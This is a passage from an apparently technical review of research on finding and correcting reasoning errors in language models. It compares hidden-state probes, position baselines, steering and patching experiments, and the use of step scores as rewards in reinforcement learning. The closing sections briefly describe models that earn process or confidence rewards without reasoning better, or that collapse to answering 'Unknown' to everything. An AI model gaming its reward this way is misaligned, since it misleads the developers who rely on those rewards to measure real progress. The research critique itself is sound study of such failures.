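Here hₜ is the vector for step t, h̄₀ is the average vector of the trace's correct steps, σ₀ measures their spread, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula needs step labels even at test time, so the teacher can't be used as a verifier. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states.

The teacher then reduces each vector to 16 numbers with contrastive principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. The contrastive version looks for directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps, which are the leading eigenvectors of

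M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the first-error vectors, and μ₀ and C₀ are those of the correct ones. For a single direction, this gives the squared difference between the means, plus the variance of the errors, minus the variance of the correct steps. Take an invented direction in which correct steps have variance 9, errors have variance 10, and the means differ by 0.5. It scores 0.25 + 10 − 9 = 1.25. Another direction, with variances of 1 and 3 and means that differ by 2, scores 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The second direction varies less overall but separates errors much better. By default, steps after the first error also contribute to the error statistics, at a quarter of the weight.

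The teacher computes seven features from the 16 numbers. Three describe where the step lies: its position, its distance from the centre, and that distance rescaled by what is normal for the trace's correct steps. The other four describe movement: the distance from the previous step, the change in movement, a running average of the squares of these two, and whether the path keeps its direction. A small neural network estimates the probability that the step is wrong from these features.

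Suppose five reasoning steps have positions 0, 1, 2, 9 and 3 along one direction, and the fourth step is the first error. The path moves by 1 at each early step and by 7 at the error. The change in movement is |9 − 2 × 2 + 1| = 6 at the error but |3 − 2 × 9 + 2| = 13 one step later, when the path moves back to 3. The largest value can come after the error, so it makes sense that GeoReason selects the first step above a cut-off instead of the highest-scoring one.

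The second version, the student, needs no labels at test time. It is a recurrent network that processes the raw step vectors in both directions, trained on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. Because it needs the whole trace, it can't flag an error while the model is still writing.

*Mind the Gap* describes a related method that needs no training and looks for sudden drops in the support for a step. The paper reports gains in deciding which answers to trust, not in locating errors accurately.

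### The localization theorem

Alvarez and Baheri prove that a method of this kind finds the first error if the error stands out clearly enough. For each step, they define a cost S(t), the average squared distance between its position and movement and those of correct steps. Let m be a typical cost for correct steps and γ the margin by which a first error exceeds it. The theorem assumes that:

- the cost of a correct step rarely rises far above m;
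- the first error costs at least m + γ, except with probability β;
- the estimated costs are within γ/4 of the true ones up to the first error, except with probability α.

With a cut-off at m + γ/2, the method names the right step, τ, with probability at least

1 − α − β − (τ − 1)q

where q is the bound on the chance that a correct step costs m + γ/4 or more. The proof is short. If the last two assumptions hold, the estimated cost of the first error is at least m + 3γ/4, which is above the cut-off. An earlier correct step can cross the cut-off only if its true cost is at least m + γ/4, and there are τ − 1 such steps.

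If α and β are 0.05 and q is 0.01, the guarantee is 80% for a first error at step 11, 50% at step 41, and zero at step 91. The guarantee weakens with length because, as in the earlier calculation, every correct step is another opportunity for a false alarm.

The theorem leaves the main question open, because it assumes that errors stand out in the hidden states. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no geometric method is guaranteed to find an error that doesn't stand out. They report that 83.9% of first errors, and 41.1% of later steps, lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the points follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, about 61% of the correct steps would also lie outside the one-standard-deviation ellipse.

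### GeoReason's results

The researchers tested GeoReason on two collections of mathematical solutions (ProcessBench and PRM800K) and two of factual text (HaluEval and TruthfulQA). Each cell gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps, then the accuracy at locating the first error.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with labels | 0.910 / 68.7% | 0.985 / 88.4% | 0.940 / 68.7% | 0.960 / 93.2% |
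| Student | 0.750 / 34.4% | 0.998 / 92.9% | 0.884 / 78.6% | 0.965 / 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 / 24.4% | 0.913 / 68.8% | 0.786 / 68.7% | 0.900 / 89.3% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 / 46.3% | 0.545 / 43.8% | 0.508 / 42.3% | 0.644 / 68.5% |

The student locates 34.4% of the errors on ProcessBench, fewer than token entropy, a baseline that measures the model's uncertainty about each token and needs no training. This result is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that both versions outperform the baselines on familiar data. ProcessBench is the most relevant of the four tests because its solutions are complete and experts marked the first error in each faulty one.

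Token entropy locates errors fairly well even though it barely distinguishes wrong steps from right ones, possibly because accuracy also counts traces where a method correctly finds no error. If half of the traces were free of errors, a method that never flagged one would score 50%. The usual ProcessBench scoring, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also follows, avoids this problem by measuring faulty and error-free solutions separately. GeoReason's accuracies therefore can't be compared with the ProcessBench scores of process reward models.

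The student's near-perfect AUROC on PRM800K also needs an explanation, since even good labellers disagree about some steps. PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error. If the researchers cut the solutions there too, the wrong step is always the last one, and a network that processes a trace from both ends could learn to spot solutions that stop without an answer. ProcessBench solutions continue after the error, so this shortcut wouldn't work there, and the student does much worse on them.

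No baseline used only the position of the step, although position is informative when every step after the first error counts as wrong.

### How the labels help the teacher

The teacher does much better than the student on ProcessBench, but part of its score may come from the labels. The teacher measures how far each step lies from the average of the correct steps, and that average includes each correct step being measured. This pulls the average towards the correct steps, even if the hidden states contain no information about errors.

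The effect can be strong even when the step vectors are pure noise. Suppose the vectors are independent and random, with the same spread in every direction. If a trace has n correct steps, the expected squared distance from the average of those steps is proportional to 1 − 1/n for a correct step and 1 + 1/n for a wrong one. With three correct steps, the values are 2/3 and 4/3. Ranking steps by this distance in 16 dimensions would then give an AUROC of about 0.91, even though the vectors contain no information about correctness. The AUROC would be about 0.78 with five correct steps and 0.65 with ten.

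If the first error is step 2, the only correct step lies exactly at the centre and σ₀ is zero. Dividing by ε then gives every later step a very large distance, which makes the error trivial to find. If step 1 is wrong, there are no correct steps to average and the formula is undefined.

Any gradual drift in the hidden states would also help the teacher, since the correct steps all come before the wrong ones. A fairer control would centre each trace on a fixed number of opening steps, whether or not they were correct.

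We can't tell from the published results how much of the teacher's score comes from its labels. The labels can't account for all of it, because the teacher also did badly on some unfamiliar data. In the following test, the researchers trained both versions on three datasets and tested them on the fourth.

| Dataset left out of training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 / 54.2% | 0.625 / 38.7% |
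| PRM800K | 0.690 / 49.8% | 0.513 / 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.867 / 69.5% | 0.583 / 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 / 89.0% | 0.514 / 50.4% |

The teacher loses most of its advantage on the two mathematical datasets, so the paper's claim that the teacher transfers stably across datasets holds only for factual text. The student also outperforms the teacher in several cells of the first table and one cell of the second, so the teacher isn't a true upper bound. On ProcessBench, the student locates errors slightly better when trained without ProcessBench solutions than with them.

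The contrast between teacher and student is sharper across language models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained on the states of one model and tested on those of another, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.901 and 0.917. The student's fell from about 0.94 to between 0.334 and 0.585, and its accuracy at locating the first error fell from about 75% to between 27% and 35%. They attribute the drop to the student not preserving the teacher's margin between right and wrong steps. A simpler reason to expect the drop is that the student learns from raw hidden states, and the 500th number in a Llama state has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Mistral state. The drop means each model needs its own student, as it needs its own probe, but it isn't evidence that the new model lacks the signal.

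### Whose hidden states GeoReason uses

GeoReason's experiments don't test whether the model that makes an error has an internal record of it. Various language models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and Alvarez and Baheri obtained hidden states by running the finished texts through their Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The other datasets are also collections of existing text. By the definitions used here, GeoReason was therefore an output-based check in these tests. It could also be applied to a model's own traces, but that would require new labels, and the signal might be weaker because a model's own errors may not conflict with its predictions.

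### Three ways for a trace to fail

Subhnil and colleagues did use the states of the models that wrote the traces. In October 2026 they published tests on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both in thinking mode, on nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They used rollouts to sort the failed traces into three types:

- In a **capability gap**, the chance of success is at most 0.1 from the beginning and never rises above that.
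- A trace **lost partway** starts with a better chance, then reaches an unrecoverable step.
- In a **near miss**, the chance is still above 0.1 at the last point tested, but the model gives a wrong answer anyway.

The invented rollout results below show the difference.

| Type | Problem only | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
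| Lost partway | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Near miss | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In the middle row, the chance first drops to zero at step 4 but recovers by step 8, so the unrecoverable step is step 12. In the real data, the first step with the lowest estimated chance was the unrecoverable step in only 15% of the lost traces at 4B and 13% at 8B.

Another attempt will probably fix a near miss. If a trace becomes unrecoverable partway through, the model could restart from before the step where that happened. Neither approach is likely to help with a capability gap.

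### What the probe detects, and what it misses

Subhnil and colleagues' main probe is a small transformer that processes the hidden states of the steps in order and is trained on outcome labels. It predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A comparison classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the position of the answer and how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting it to the hidden states.

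They then counted how many failed traces the probe missed, where a miss means it gave the finished trace at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type | Share of failed traces, 8B | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

These high rates are consistent with the AUROC. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe rarely gives a trace less than a 50% chance of being correct. A stricter cut-off would miss fewer failures but reject more correct traces.

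The probe is more confident in traces beyond recovery ("lost" traces) than in traces that could still have succeeded ("near misses"). After controls for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, lost traces from the 8B model were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to escape detection than near misses. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points. Perhaps the model has settled on a wrong answer in a lost trace but not yet in a near miss, but the experiment doesn't test this.

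Whether lost traces score higher than near misses depends on the probe, even when the hidden states are the same. The researchers trained another probe on the same states, using rollout success rates as labels for the failed traces, and the order reversed. At 8B, the original probe scored a random lost trace above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the new probe did so only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues think the new labels caused the reversal, because a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the end. But the two probes also differed in how they weighted steps and whether they could use later ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

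### The length rule

Unrecoverable steps tend to come late. In the median lost trace, the step is 70% of the way through at 4B and 75% at 8B. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that ignores everything except the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule uses a single number, f, chosen on other problems. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the label, so this one would be a hit if the unrecoverable step was labeled anywhere from 13 to 17.

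They tried three kinds of probe. The pointer probe is trained to predict the position of the unrecoverable step directly from a finished trace. The value probe is trained to predict rollout success rates, and a program computes the step from those predictions. The outcome probe is trained only on final answers, and the predicted step is the one where its score drops most.

| Probe | Lost traces tested | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs won by the probe |
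|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer, 4B, separate labels | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value, 8B | about 2,850 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |
| Outcome, 4B | 205 to 242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |

The ten runs in the first row used two training variants, which scored 46.3% (shown) and 45.2%. The pointer probe did about as well as the rule, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points. The value and outcome probes did clearly worse. Predicting a success rate of zero at every step would have been more accurate on average than the value probe's estimates.

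Two results weakly suggest that the pointer probe uses more than length. First, averaging the five probes from the better variant beat the rule by 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0, though averaging the other five gained only 1.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Second, in each run, either the probe or the rule, but not both, was right on 32% to 37% of the traces, so always choosing the right one would raise the hit rate to about 64%. But nobody has shown how to choose, and two noisy predictors would often disagree even if neither used any information about the error.

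The test was also easier than real use, because every trace in it had an unrecoverable step. A user would first have to tell these traces apart from successes, capability gaps and near misses.

A measurement by Subhnil and colleagues bears on GeoReason's central idea. They calculated how far each step's hidden state lay from the states in correct traces of the same problem. This distance picked out the unrecoverable step with an AUROC of only 0.55 at 4B and 0.56 at 8B, while the step's position alone reached 0.69 and 0.74. The reference states came from other traces, unlike those used for the teacher's centre, so the test trace's labels couldn't shift the centre towards that trace's correct steps.

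Simple position rules also compare well with verifiers that read text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 real agent traces in which the faulty step was not consistently early or late. Always choosing the middle step was right 10% of the time on information-retrieval tasks and 3% on software tasks. The judge never identified the exact step, although its answer was within two steps of it in 18% of traces.

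### Locating the step with rollouts

Sampling continuations can also locate the unrecoverable step, without a probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that tests every second step and then repeatedly halves the interval in which the chance of success is lost. The search came within two steps of the label in 80.4% of lost traces and tested an average of 6.6 points per trace.

This is far higher than the probes' 46%, but the comparison is unfair because the search used the same stored rollouts that had produced the labels, which partly guaranteed agreement. The search also takes a lot of compute. With four to eight rollouts per point, it needs about 26 to 53 continuations per trace, each up to 4,096 tokens long. It also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, to tell which continuations succeed. The method is therefore better suited to labelling training data than to checking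 new problems.

### Why the probes may have fallen short

Noisy labels may have limited every method. Subhnil and colleagues compared their rollout labels with more thorough ones and found 64% agreement when using 8 rollouts and 75% when using 16. Even a perfect probe would therefore miss many of the labelled steps, and its highest possible score is unknown. They consider label noise the more serious of two problems.

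The other is the misalignment described earlier, which made the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. Since each step has at least 400 tokens, the reading could come from the previous step. The two-step tolerance allows for a shift of that size in the predicted position, but it can't supply information that appears only at the end of a step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. Their negative result therefore applies to these probes and stored states, and a better probe might still find the first wrong step.

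### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GeoReason's abstract suggests that hidden states reveal where reasoning goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues, however, found that a rule with one number does as well as a trained probe. The two studies' designs differ in almost every way.

| | GeoReason | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | first error | unrecoverable step |
| Who wrote the traces | mostly other models | the model being probed |
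| Source of the labels | existing benchmarks | 4 to 16 rollouts per point |
| Typical step | a line, sentence or paragraph | at least 400 tokens |
| Correct prediction | the exact step | within two steps |
| Baseline using position or length | none | length rule |

The lack of a position baseline for GeoReason probably explains much of the contrast. In a 20-step trace, a random guess would come within two steps of the target about a quarter of the time, so the pointer probe's 46% would have looked like a success if it had been compared only with chance. The comparison with the length rule showed how little the hidden states had contributed. GeoReason's scores have not been tested this way. Its usable version also did worse than token entropy on ProcessBench, so the evidence that it can locate errors is weaker than the abstract suggests, even before any comparison with a position baseline.

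The choice of target could also account for a real difference. A false calculation occurs at a particular place in the text, and the model's internal state may change as soon as it processes that line. The unrecoverable step depends on what the model would do next and may not coincide with any visible event. Subhnil and colleagues note that even a perfect judge of local validity might not find it. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a probe that locates first errors. GeoReason's result, even if it held up under better controls, would not show that a probe can find the unrecoverable step.

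A test to separate these explanations would need one set of traces labeled for both targets, with correctly aligned steps and hidden states from the model that wrote the traces. It would compare the same probe with a position rule on each target. Qwen3 traces with rollout labels already exist, but they lack expert labels for the first error, which are hard to obtain for traces of up to 16,000 tokens.

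## Whether the internal signal can be used to correct the error

A probe only detects wrong steps, but its scores could help correct them in two ways. A program could use the scores to decide which solution to keep or when to try again, or it could change the model's internal state while the model writes. Changing the state along the signal can work only if the signal helps cause the error. For example, a hidden state may record that a problem is hard, and so predict a wrong answer, while the error arises elsewhere in the network. Erasing that record would not correct the error. Researchers test whether the signal plays a causal role by altering the internal state and observing what happens to the output.

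### Steering, clamping and patching

Steering moves a hidden state h along a chosen direction v, usually by adding a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average states of correct and wrong traces. Clamping fixes one transcoder feature at a set value, such as zero, while the rest of the model runs as usual. Patching brings in a hidden state from another run:

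h′ = (1 − α) h + α h(other run)

With α = 1 the new state replaces the old one, and with smaller values the two are blended.

If altering part of a model's internal computation leads it to the right answer, that part can influence the answer. But almost any disturbance makes a model write something different, and the new text is sometimes right. A good experiment therefore includes a control, such as adding a random vector of the same size as the original change.

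### Two arithmetic errors corrected through single features

Zhao and colleagues used their graph-based verifier, CRV, to choose which features to alter. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was evaluating 7*((5+9)+7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. By examining the inputs most important to CRV, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

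In the other case, the expression was −(5+(4*9)). The model correctly reached 41, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The multiplication signal seemed too weak. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These examples show that a single feature can determine whether a step is wrong or right. They can't show how often the method works, because the researchers selected them. The paper doesn't report a success rate over a set of errors or compare the results with clamping other features, and it describes the study as exploratory.

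The first feature is in the last layer, so setting it to zero directly changes the scores of possible next words. The faulty step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so blocking the word "Multiply" at that point might also have corrected the error, without access to the model's internals.

Multiplication isn't an error in itself either, since the corrected solution to the first problem multiplies in its next step. The two repairs changed the multiplication signal in opposite directions, and a person had to work out which change was needed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the error signatures in their graphs play a causal role in the errors. Their interventions support this for two multiplication features but didn't manipulate graph density or most of the other measurements CRV uses.

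### Four attempts on competition problems

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their probes for wrong final answers. They tried four ways of using the signal on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and called it "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect an error but not to correct it.

**Steering.** They took the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the error direction ŵ and changed the hidden states during generation:

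h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 55% or 56% at strengths from 0.5 to 5, then fell to 47% at strength 8. The 7B model's largest gain was from 60% to 64%, at strength 8. If these tests used the 200 evaluation problems, each accuracy is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the gains could be noise.

The formula is also an odd way to push a model towards correct reasoning. It multiplies the state's component along ŵ by 1 − α, so a strength of 1 removes the component and a strength of 2 reverses it. If positive values indicate an error and negative values sound reasoning, a sound state at −3 moves to +3 at strength 2 and to +21 at strength 8. Strong steering would then push sound reasoning towards the error side, so the 3B model's loss at strength 8 is weak evidence about whether the signal is causal.

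**Selection.** The probe then chose among 12 sampled solutions to each problem.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect selection | 88% | 91% |

The probe did much worse than majority voting, which shows that it is poor at ranking different solutions to the same problem, as its weak scores in the difficulty control had suggested. The result isn't evidence about causation, because choosing among solutions doesn't change the model's computation. Other probes may rank better. Selecting solutions with the *ReProbe* probes, which were trained on step labels, gave better results than taking a single solution from Qwen3-8B.

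**Prompted revision.** The researchers also asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points for both models. Revising only the wrong solutions, which requires a perfect detector, raised it by just 1 point, so a better probe could hardly have helped. But the researchers didn't tell the models which step looked suspicious, or even that there was an error, so a verifier that pointed to the faulty step might still do better.

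The last test used problems that a model solved only some of the time. The researchers patched hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. They also tried subtracting the error direction again.

| Change to the hidden state | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced by the state from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Blended, 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
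| Blended, 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, strength 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues treat the collapse under blending as their strongest evidence that the signal has no causal role. However, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which fits that conclusion poorly. The increase may mean very little, because the 7B figures are consistent with a sample as small as 15 problems, where it would amount to going from five correct answers to seven. But a sample that small can't establish that the signal has no causal role either.

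### A signal with no causal role, or a crude intervention

The two groups' results don't directly contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues altered one interpretable feature in two chosen arithmetic problems, where the model only had to pick a different operation. Yuan and colleagues altered whole hidden states, or a direction through them, and measured average accuracy on competition problems. Solutions to competition problems can go wrong in many ways, and making a hidden state look less like an error doesn't supply the correct step.

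The patching results suggest that the method was crude. For both models, replacing the whole state did less damage than blending it half and half with the correct one. If the content of the correct state were the problem, replacing the whole state should have done more damage. A possible explanation is that blending may create a state the model can't produce, whereas a whole state taken from another solution is one it can. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers patched one token or every new token.

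Steering along a probe's weights can also change parts of the hidden state that are unrelated to the error. Suppose one number in the hidden state contains the error signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. A good classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, which gives it weights of 1 and −1. Wrong and right states differ, on average, only in the first number, but steering along the weights would change the second as well.

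In practice, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the one in which the two classes differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes 150 probes trained to recognise hidden states that help a model reach the right answer. The median cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 would mean the same direction.

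But a poorly chosen direction can't explain every failure. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target using arithmetic, with explicit backtracking. A program can check after each move whether the target is still reachable. The model was also small enough to make testing many layers, attention heads and token positions practical. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

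Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model in three ways: along probe weights, along the difference between average states, and along vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. None of these consistently improved its reasoning. The failure of the optimised vectors is the most informative, because they don't depend on a probe. The experiments covered only one tiny model and one kind of puzzle, but they suggest that the problem may be using the same direction for every question. One puzzle may require multiplying 10 by 50 and another subtracting 75, and no single vector can produce both steps. Steering may work better for behaviour that is similar on every problem, such as a verifier's strictness, which Zhou and colleagues increased this way.

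Studies that don't focus on mathematical steps report similar failures. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods for correcting errors through a model's internals. The best had no net benefit at standard strength and corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at high strength. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested steering on medical questions. Steering along a readable failure signal gained 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and stronger steering lost 3.8. Erasing the signal, however, made the answers worse. The paper notes that the erased direction may be necessary for correct reasoning, or may overlap with other directions that are.

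### Transplanting states into direct answers

Patching has worked much better in experiments where the model was about to answer without any written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems step by step and saved its hidden states. They then told the model to give only the final answer, and replaced the hidden state at the end of this prompt with one of the saved states. Without a patch, the model answered 8.7% of the questions correctly. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the questions, including all but six of the 211 that the model had got wrong when it reasoned in writing.

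A question counts toward the 99.5% if any patch solves it, and a typical question has well over a thousand possible patches, one for each combination of token and tested layer. For questions with a wrong written solution, an average of only 12.6% of patches succeeded. In a sample of successful patches, random vectors of the same length reproduced 20.7% of the successes, so most successes depended on what the state contained.

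The patched state did not necessarily contain the solution. Patches were most successful when they made the model write out full reasoning, which led to the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only an answer. States from early in the trace worked best. In one example, the original solution correctly found that a flight would take 5 hours, then wrongly subtracted 3. The successful patch came from the word "Rate", well before that mistake, so it started a new attempt rather than repairing the error. Mehrafarin and colleagues did not compare their patches with sampling the same number of new solutions.

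A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a separate direction for each question. They averaged the saved states that led to the right answer when patched in (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻), and combined the two:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

The researchers rotated the model's last hidden state once, to point along d, before the model began its direct answer. The table gives average accuracy over 25 tasks.

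| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

Using each question's own direction corrected 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without written reasoning, and 70% for Qwen. But building this direction requires knowing the correct answer, because the saved states are sorted by whether they lead to it. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the states that lead to the right answer may just be those that make the model say "true", so the direction can contain the answer itself. On arithmetic, however, the model wrote short calculations after the rotation. Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, and so did predicting a question's direction from the prompt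 alone. The method therefore can't yet correct errors on questions whose answers aren't already known.

Accuracy can depend heavily on how a state is inserted. Rotating the hidden state towards c⁺ once gave 80% accuracy for Llama and 82% for Qwen, but rotating it at every new token reduced both to 6%. A collapse like the one Yuan and colleagues saw can therefore come from how researchers apply a patch, even when the state they insert is useful.

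### Which failures can be repaired

Some failures leave little to repair, especially the capability gaps that Subhnil and colleagues described. Even when a trace became unrecoverable partway through, its chance of success was usually already low just before that step. Restarting from that point would therefore often fail too, though some of these traces still had a chance above 25%.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the written steps of a much weaker model, which solved 27.8% of its problems. Only 32.9% of the model's failed solutions contained a false equation that the method could locate, and in 51.6% of those the first step was already false. At most 16% of failures therefore had a correct beginning to keep. Telling the model what kind of error it had made fixed 18.5% of failures in the training set, compared with 15.1% for a retry without that information.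 In the test set, telling the model fixed only 12.3%. A stronger model that makes isolated slips late in a solution might benefit more.

A failed attempt may still help to decide what to try next. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, studied 1,423 cases in which a small model had failed at least one of ten attempts at a problem. Besides retrying, they tried raising the randomness at one point in the solution, and mixing the model's token scores with those of its pre-training checkpoint:

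mixed score = 0.7 × model's score + 0.3 × checkpoint's score

Unlike retrying, mixing can change which token is most likely. If the model scores two tokens 3 and 2 while the checkpoint scores them 0 and 4, the mixed scores are 2.1 and 2.6, so the second token becomes the more likely one.

Retrying was enough in 43% of cases, and no method worked in 20%. In the remaining 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another method did at least 5 points better. Islah and colleagues chose a method for each case from patterns in the token probabilities of the failed attempts, without using the meaning of the text. In that 37%, this raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. It lowered the rate by 7.2 points in the other cases, so the overall rate rose only from 37.2% to 37.3%.

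The gain in the selected group is also partly a result of how the group was defined, since it included only cases where something other than a retry had worked better. A user couldn't identify these cases without first trying all the methods. Intervening where the model and its checkpoint disagreed unusually strongly was not consistently better than intervening at a random position. It was 6.9 points worse for the Qwen3 models and 11.4 points better for a distilled DeepSeek model.

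## Internal step scores in training and supervision

Developers can also use step scores in training, where they adjust a model's weights to reduce errors in later attempts rather than altering its hidden states during one attempt. The scores could indicate which parts of a solution to reinforce. But a model trained to get high scores may learn to do so without reasoning any better.

### From a step score to a reward

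In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes text with high rewards more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several solutions to the same problem. The credit for each solution, called its advantage, is

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the pencil problem. Two reach the right answer, 14, and get a reward of 1. The other two reach 13 and get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right solutions get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so training discourages the correct multiplication in a wrong solution as strongly as the incorrect subtraction.

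Step scores can divide the credit among the steps of a solution. One simple rule multiplies a positive advantage by the step's score and a negative advantage by one minus the score. The table applies this rule to a solution that ends at 13, using invented scores.

| Step | Score | Credit from the final answer only | Credit with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.95 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 36 − 8 = 26 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.90 |
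| 26 / 2 = 13 | 0.90 | −1 | −0.10 |

If the model later corrected the error and reached 14, scoring by the final answer alone would give the false subtraction a credit of 1, while this rule would give it 0.10.

When every solution in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) trained three small Qwen models on deduction problems, half of which had no answer. After GRPO training on the linear algebra version, all three models answered "Unknown" to every question. The rule in the table can't help with a group of wrong solutions, because it multiplies the advantages, which are all zero. To help, the step scores would have to count as rewards themselves, but the model could then earn rewards without solving the problem.

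Liu and colleagues tried many such process rewards, and none gave a useful signal for any of the three models on either dataset. They divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit step tags. The rewards came from an AI judge, a program that matched intermediate values, or the entropy of the token probabilities, and some versions combined them with the outcome reward. Adding one correct solution to each group worked much better, raising the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on the linear algebra problems from 50% to 99.3%. The experiments did not include hidden states, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

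*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a better result with entropy. Its method uses entropy to vary the credit within a solution but still ties the credit to the outcome, and it beat standard GRPO for two model sizes on five mathematics benchmarks. The tasks may explain the difference. If a model already solves some of the problems, the final answers show which solutions to encourage, and entropy is needed only to distribute the credit within them.

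### Confidence as the only reward

Other researchers have used a model's own confidence as the whole reward, which removes the need for correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) does this with a measure called self-certainty. For each token it is

c = −(1 / |V|) × sum over all tokens v of log(|V| × p(v))

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and the reward is the average of c over the solution. With a vocabulary of two tokens, c is 0 if both have probability 0.5 and 0.51 if one has probability 0.9. The formula gives the same value whichever token is the right one. Since it needs only token probabilities, it counts as an output-based signal here.

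In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, or some 2,560 problems, and then fell, sometimes below its starting level, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Most of the early gain came from the models following the format instructions better. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at earlier reasoning, became rarer. Models that had already been instruction-tuned gained little or got worse.

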